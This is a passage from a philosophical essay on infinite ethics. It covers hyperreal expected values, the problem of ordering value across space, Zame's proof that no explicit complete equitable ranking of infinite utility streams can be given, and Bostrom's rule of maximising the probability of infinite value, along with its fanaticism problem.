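Expected values raise the same problem. In the St Petersburg gamble, with its prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each prize adds 1 to the expected value. Adding them prize by prize gives 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, or ω. But Ord adds them in order of value, with a step for every whole number, including those that aren't prizes. The running total then reaches 3 by the eighth step and 10 by the 1,024th, so the expected value is about the base-2 logarithm of ω. Against a benchmark of ω, the gamble scores 1 by the first method and an infinitesimal amount by the second. Anyone who wanted the average fraction of value that humanity will achieve would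 have to decide which method to use.

When we add up value across space, we also have to choose where to start. Ord adds up the value inside a sphere or cube that grows from some central point. Bostrom shows that the same world can seem infinitely bad from one starting point and infinitely good from another. His example is a line of locations with the same values as the football team, …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. If we start at the location worth −1 and add one location on each side at every step, the running totals are −1, −3, −5 and so on, which gives −2ω + 1. If we start at the location worth 1, they are 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives 2ω − 1.

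This example depends on locations that get better without limit in one direction and worse without limit in the other. If there is a limit on how good or bad a region of a given size can be, moving the centre a finite distance hardly affects the score, because the move changes only what lies near the surface of the growing sphere, and the sphere's volume grows faster than its surface. A universe that is half as good as the benchmark everywhere scores a half from any centre. Ord thinks his method needs much more work before it could apply to our universe, because relativity complicates the division of the universe into space and time.

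### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

Ord's method must be either incomplete or arbitrary. If we accept only the comparisons on which every ultrafilter agrees, we get the same gaps in the ranking as with the overtaking criterion. If we pick one ultrafilter, every pair of futures has a ranking, but nobody can fully specify which ultrafilter they have picked.

Economists have shown that other methods face the same choice if they meet two modest requirements. One stream of value must count as better than another if it is better at some time and never worse, and swapping the values at finitely many times must not change how good a stream is. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings meeting both requirements exist. But his proof relied on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume they can pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule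 for picking. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) recounts that Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could describe such a ranking explicitly.

*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) confirmed the conjecture. The proof is easiest to follow for streams in which every year is worth 0 or 1. Suppose we produce two streams, A and B, by tossing a fair coin for each year of each stream, and the ranking is simple enough that A has a definite probability of being better. Swapping finitely many years never affects which stream is better, and for random streams, any event with this property has a probability of either 0 or 1. By symmetry, B is as likely to be better as A, so neither probability can be 1 and both must be 0. A and B are therefore almost certain to be equally good.

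Turning over A's first coin changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The new stream is just as random as A, so it too is almost certain to be exactly as good as B. A and the new stream would be equally good. But they differ only in the first year, so one of them is better under the first requirement. This contradiction shows that the probability can't exist. Mathematicians call a ranking like this non-measurable. Zame used this to show that nobody can define a ranking and also prove, from the standard axioms of mathematics, that it is complete and meets both requirements.

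Luc Lauwers reached a similar result by a different route, and Ram Sewak Dubey extended it to rankings that need only respect improvements at every time. Zame was wrong, however, to claim that any ranking that ignores finite reorderings must leave almost all pairs of streams tied or unranked, in a technical sense of "almost all". Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that there is a complete ranking of this kind on which two random streams have zero probability of being tied. Zame's main results still hold, because his proofs use the claim only for measurable rankings, for which it is true. Greinecker and Nielsen's ranking depends on the axiom of choice, so it can't be described explicitly.

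One escape is to require a ranking to favor an improved stream only if it improves in nearly every period, so that the share of improved periods approaches 100%. In *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) prove that an explicit complete ranking is then possible if and only if each period has finitely many possible levels of value. We can see why by ranking streams by their long-run averages. If the levels are 0, 1 and 2, improving in nearly every period raises the average by at least 1. If the levels can be any fraction, the improvements might be 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which would leave the average unchanged.

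*A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) uses Dubey's earlier result to show that no explicit complete ranking can meet a slightly different requirement if the possible levels include a series ordered like the integers, with no highest or lowest member.

Long-run averages are explicit, but they lose the sensitivity to finite differences in value that made hyperreal numbers attractive. A civilisation could suffer for its first billion years without lowering its average. I would rather accept that some futures have no definite score. Futures with a steady level of value still have definite fractions on every ultrafilter, and I see little loss in having no score for a civilisation whose good and bad periods keep doubling in length.

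### Maximising the chance of infinite value

Someone who doesn't want to compare infinite futures could try to make an infinitely good one as likely as possible. George Schlesinger suggested this for Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an eternity in heaven makes it worth believing in God. He said that if every option has infinite expected value, we should choose the one most likely to secure the reward.

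Bostrom extends this into a rule that also accounts for infinite harm. For each act, we take the probability of a world with infinite good and at most finite bad, and subtract the probability of a world with infinite bad and at most finite good. We should choose the act with the highest result, and break ties by comparing the acts' expected value on the assumption that the world is finite.

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so this goal always has a supremum, and with finitely many acts it has a maximum. Bostrom assumes that people have only finitely many acts available at any one time. With infinitely many, there may be no maximum. Suppose our descendants can make one attempt to create an endless supply of happy lives, and preparing for n centuries gives it an n/(n + 1) chance of success. One century gives a chance of 50%, nine give 90% and 99 give 99%. Another century always raises the chance,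 but if they prepare forever, they never make the attempt.

Bostrom's rule gives infinite value absolute priority, so raising its probability from 99% to 99.1% would be worth any finite sacrifice. So would every later improvement, even though the supremum shows that the remaining gains in probability are small. The rule therefore doesn't fit an idea Bostrom mentions, that when no act is best, any act with "rather good" expected results might count as right.

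Bostrom's rule faces what he calls the fanaticism problem. It would require an act that raised the chance of infinite good by one part in 10¹⁶, even if the act was certain to destroy a million species like ours. He considers the reply that far-fetched routes to infinite good and infinite harm cancel out, but they would have to cancel exactly, and our hunches about them are unlikely to balance so well. A better reply is that the most likely route to infinite value is for our descendants to discover new physics, so we should do ordinary things such as ending hunger and avoiding extinction. This may be right, but it means that whether genocide is wrong depends on a guess about physics.

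Ord's method is fanatical in the same way, since it ranks any ordinary chance of ω above any finite future. He suspects that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand, rather than in changing these values, so that people may sometimes choose an option that isn't the best.

Maximising the probability of infinite value also ignores how good the infinite future would be. Compare a certainty of 1 unit a year forever with a 99% chance of 1,000 units a year forever and extinction otherwise. Bostrom's basic rule favours the certainty. With hyperreal numbers, the certainty is worth ω and the gamble is worth 990ω. As Carlsmith argues in *On Infinite Ethics*, being willing to prioritise infinities doesn't help much, because the hard part is valuing different infinite outcomes and gambles between them.

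The probability of infinite value can still measure how well a plan does. If humanity has a 1% chance of an infinitely good future and could have had a 4% chance, it has a quarter of the chance it could have had. But this measure scores plans rather than futures. Once a future has happened, it either was infinitely good or wasn't, so 1 unit of value a year forever gets the same top score as 1,000 units a year forever.
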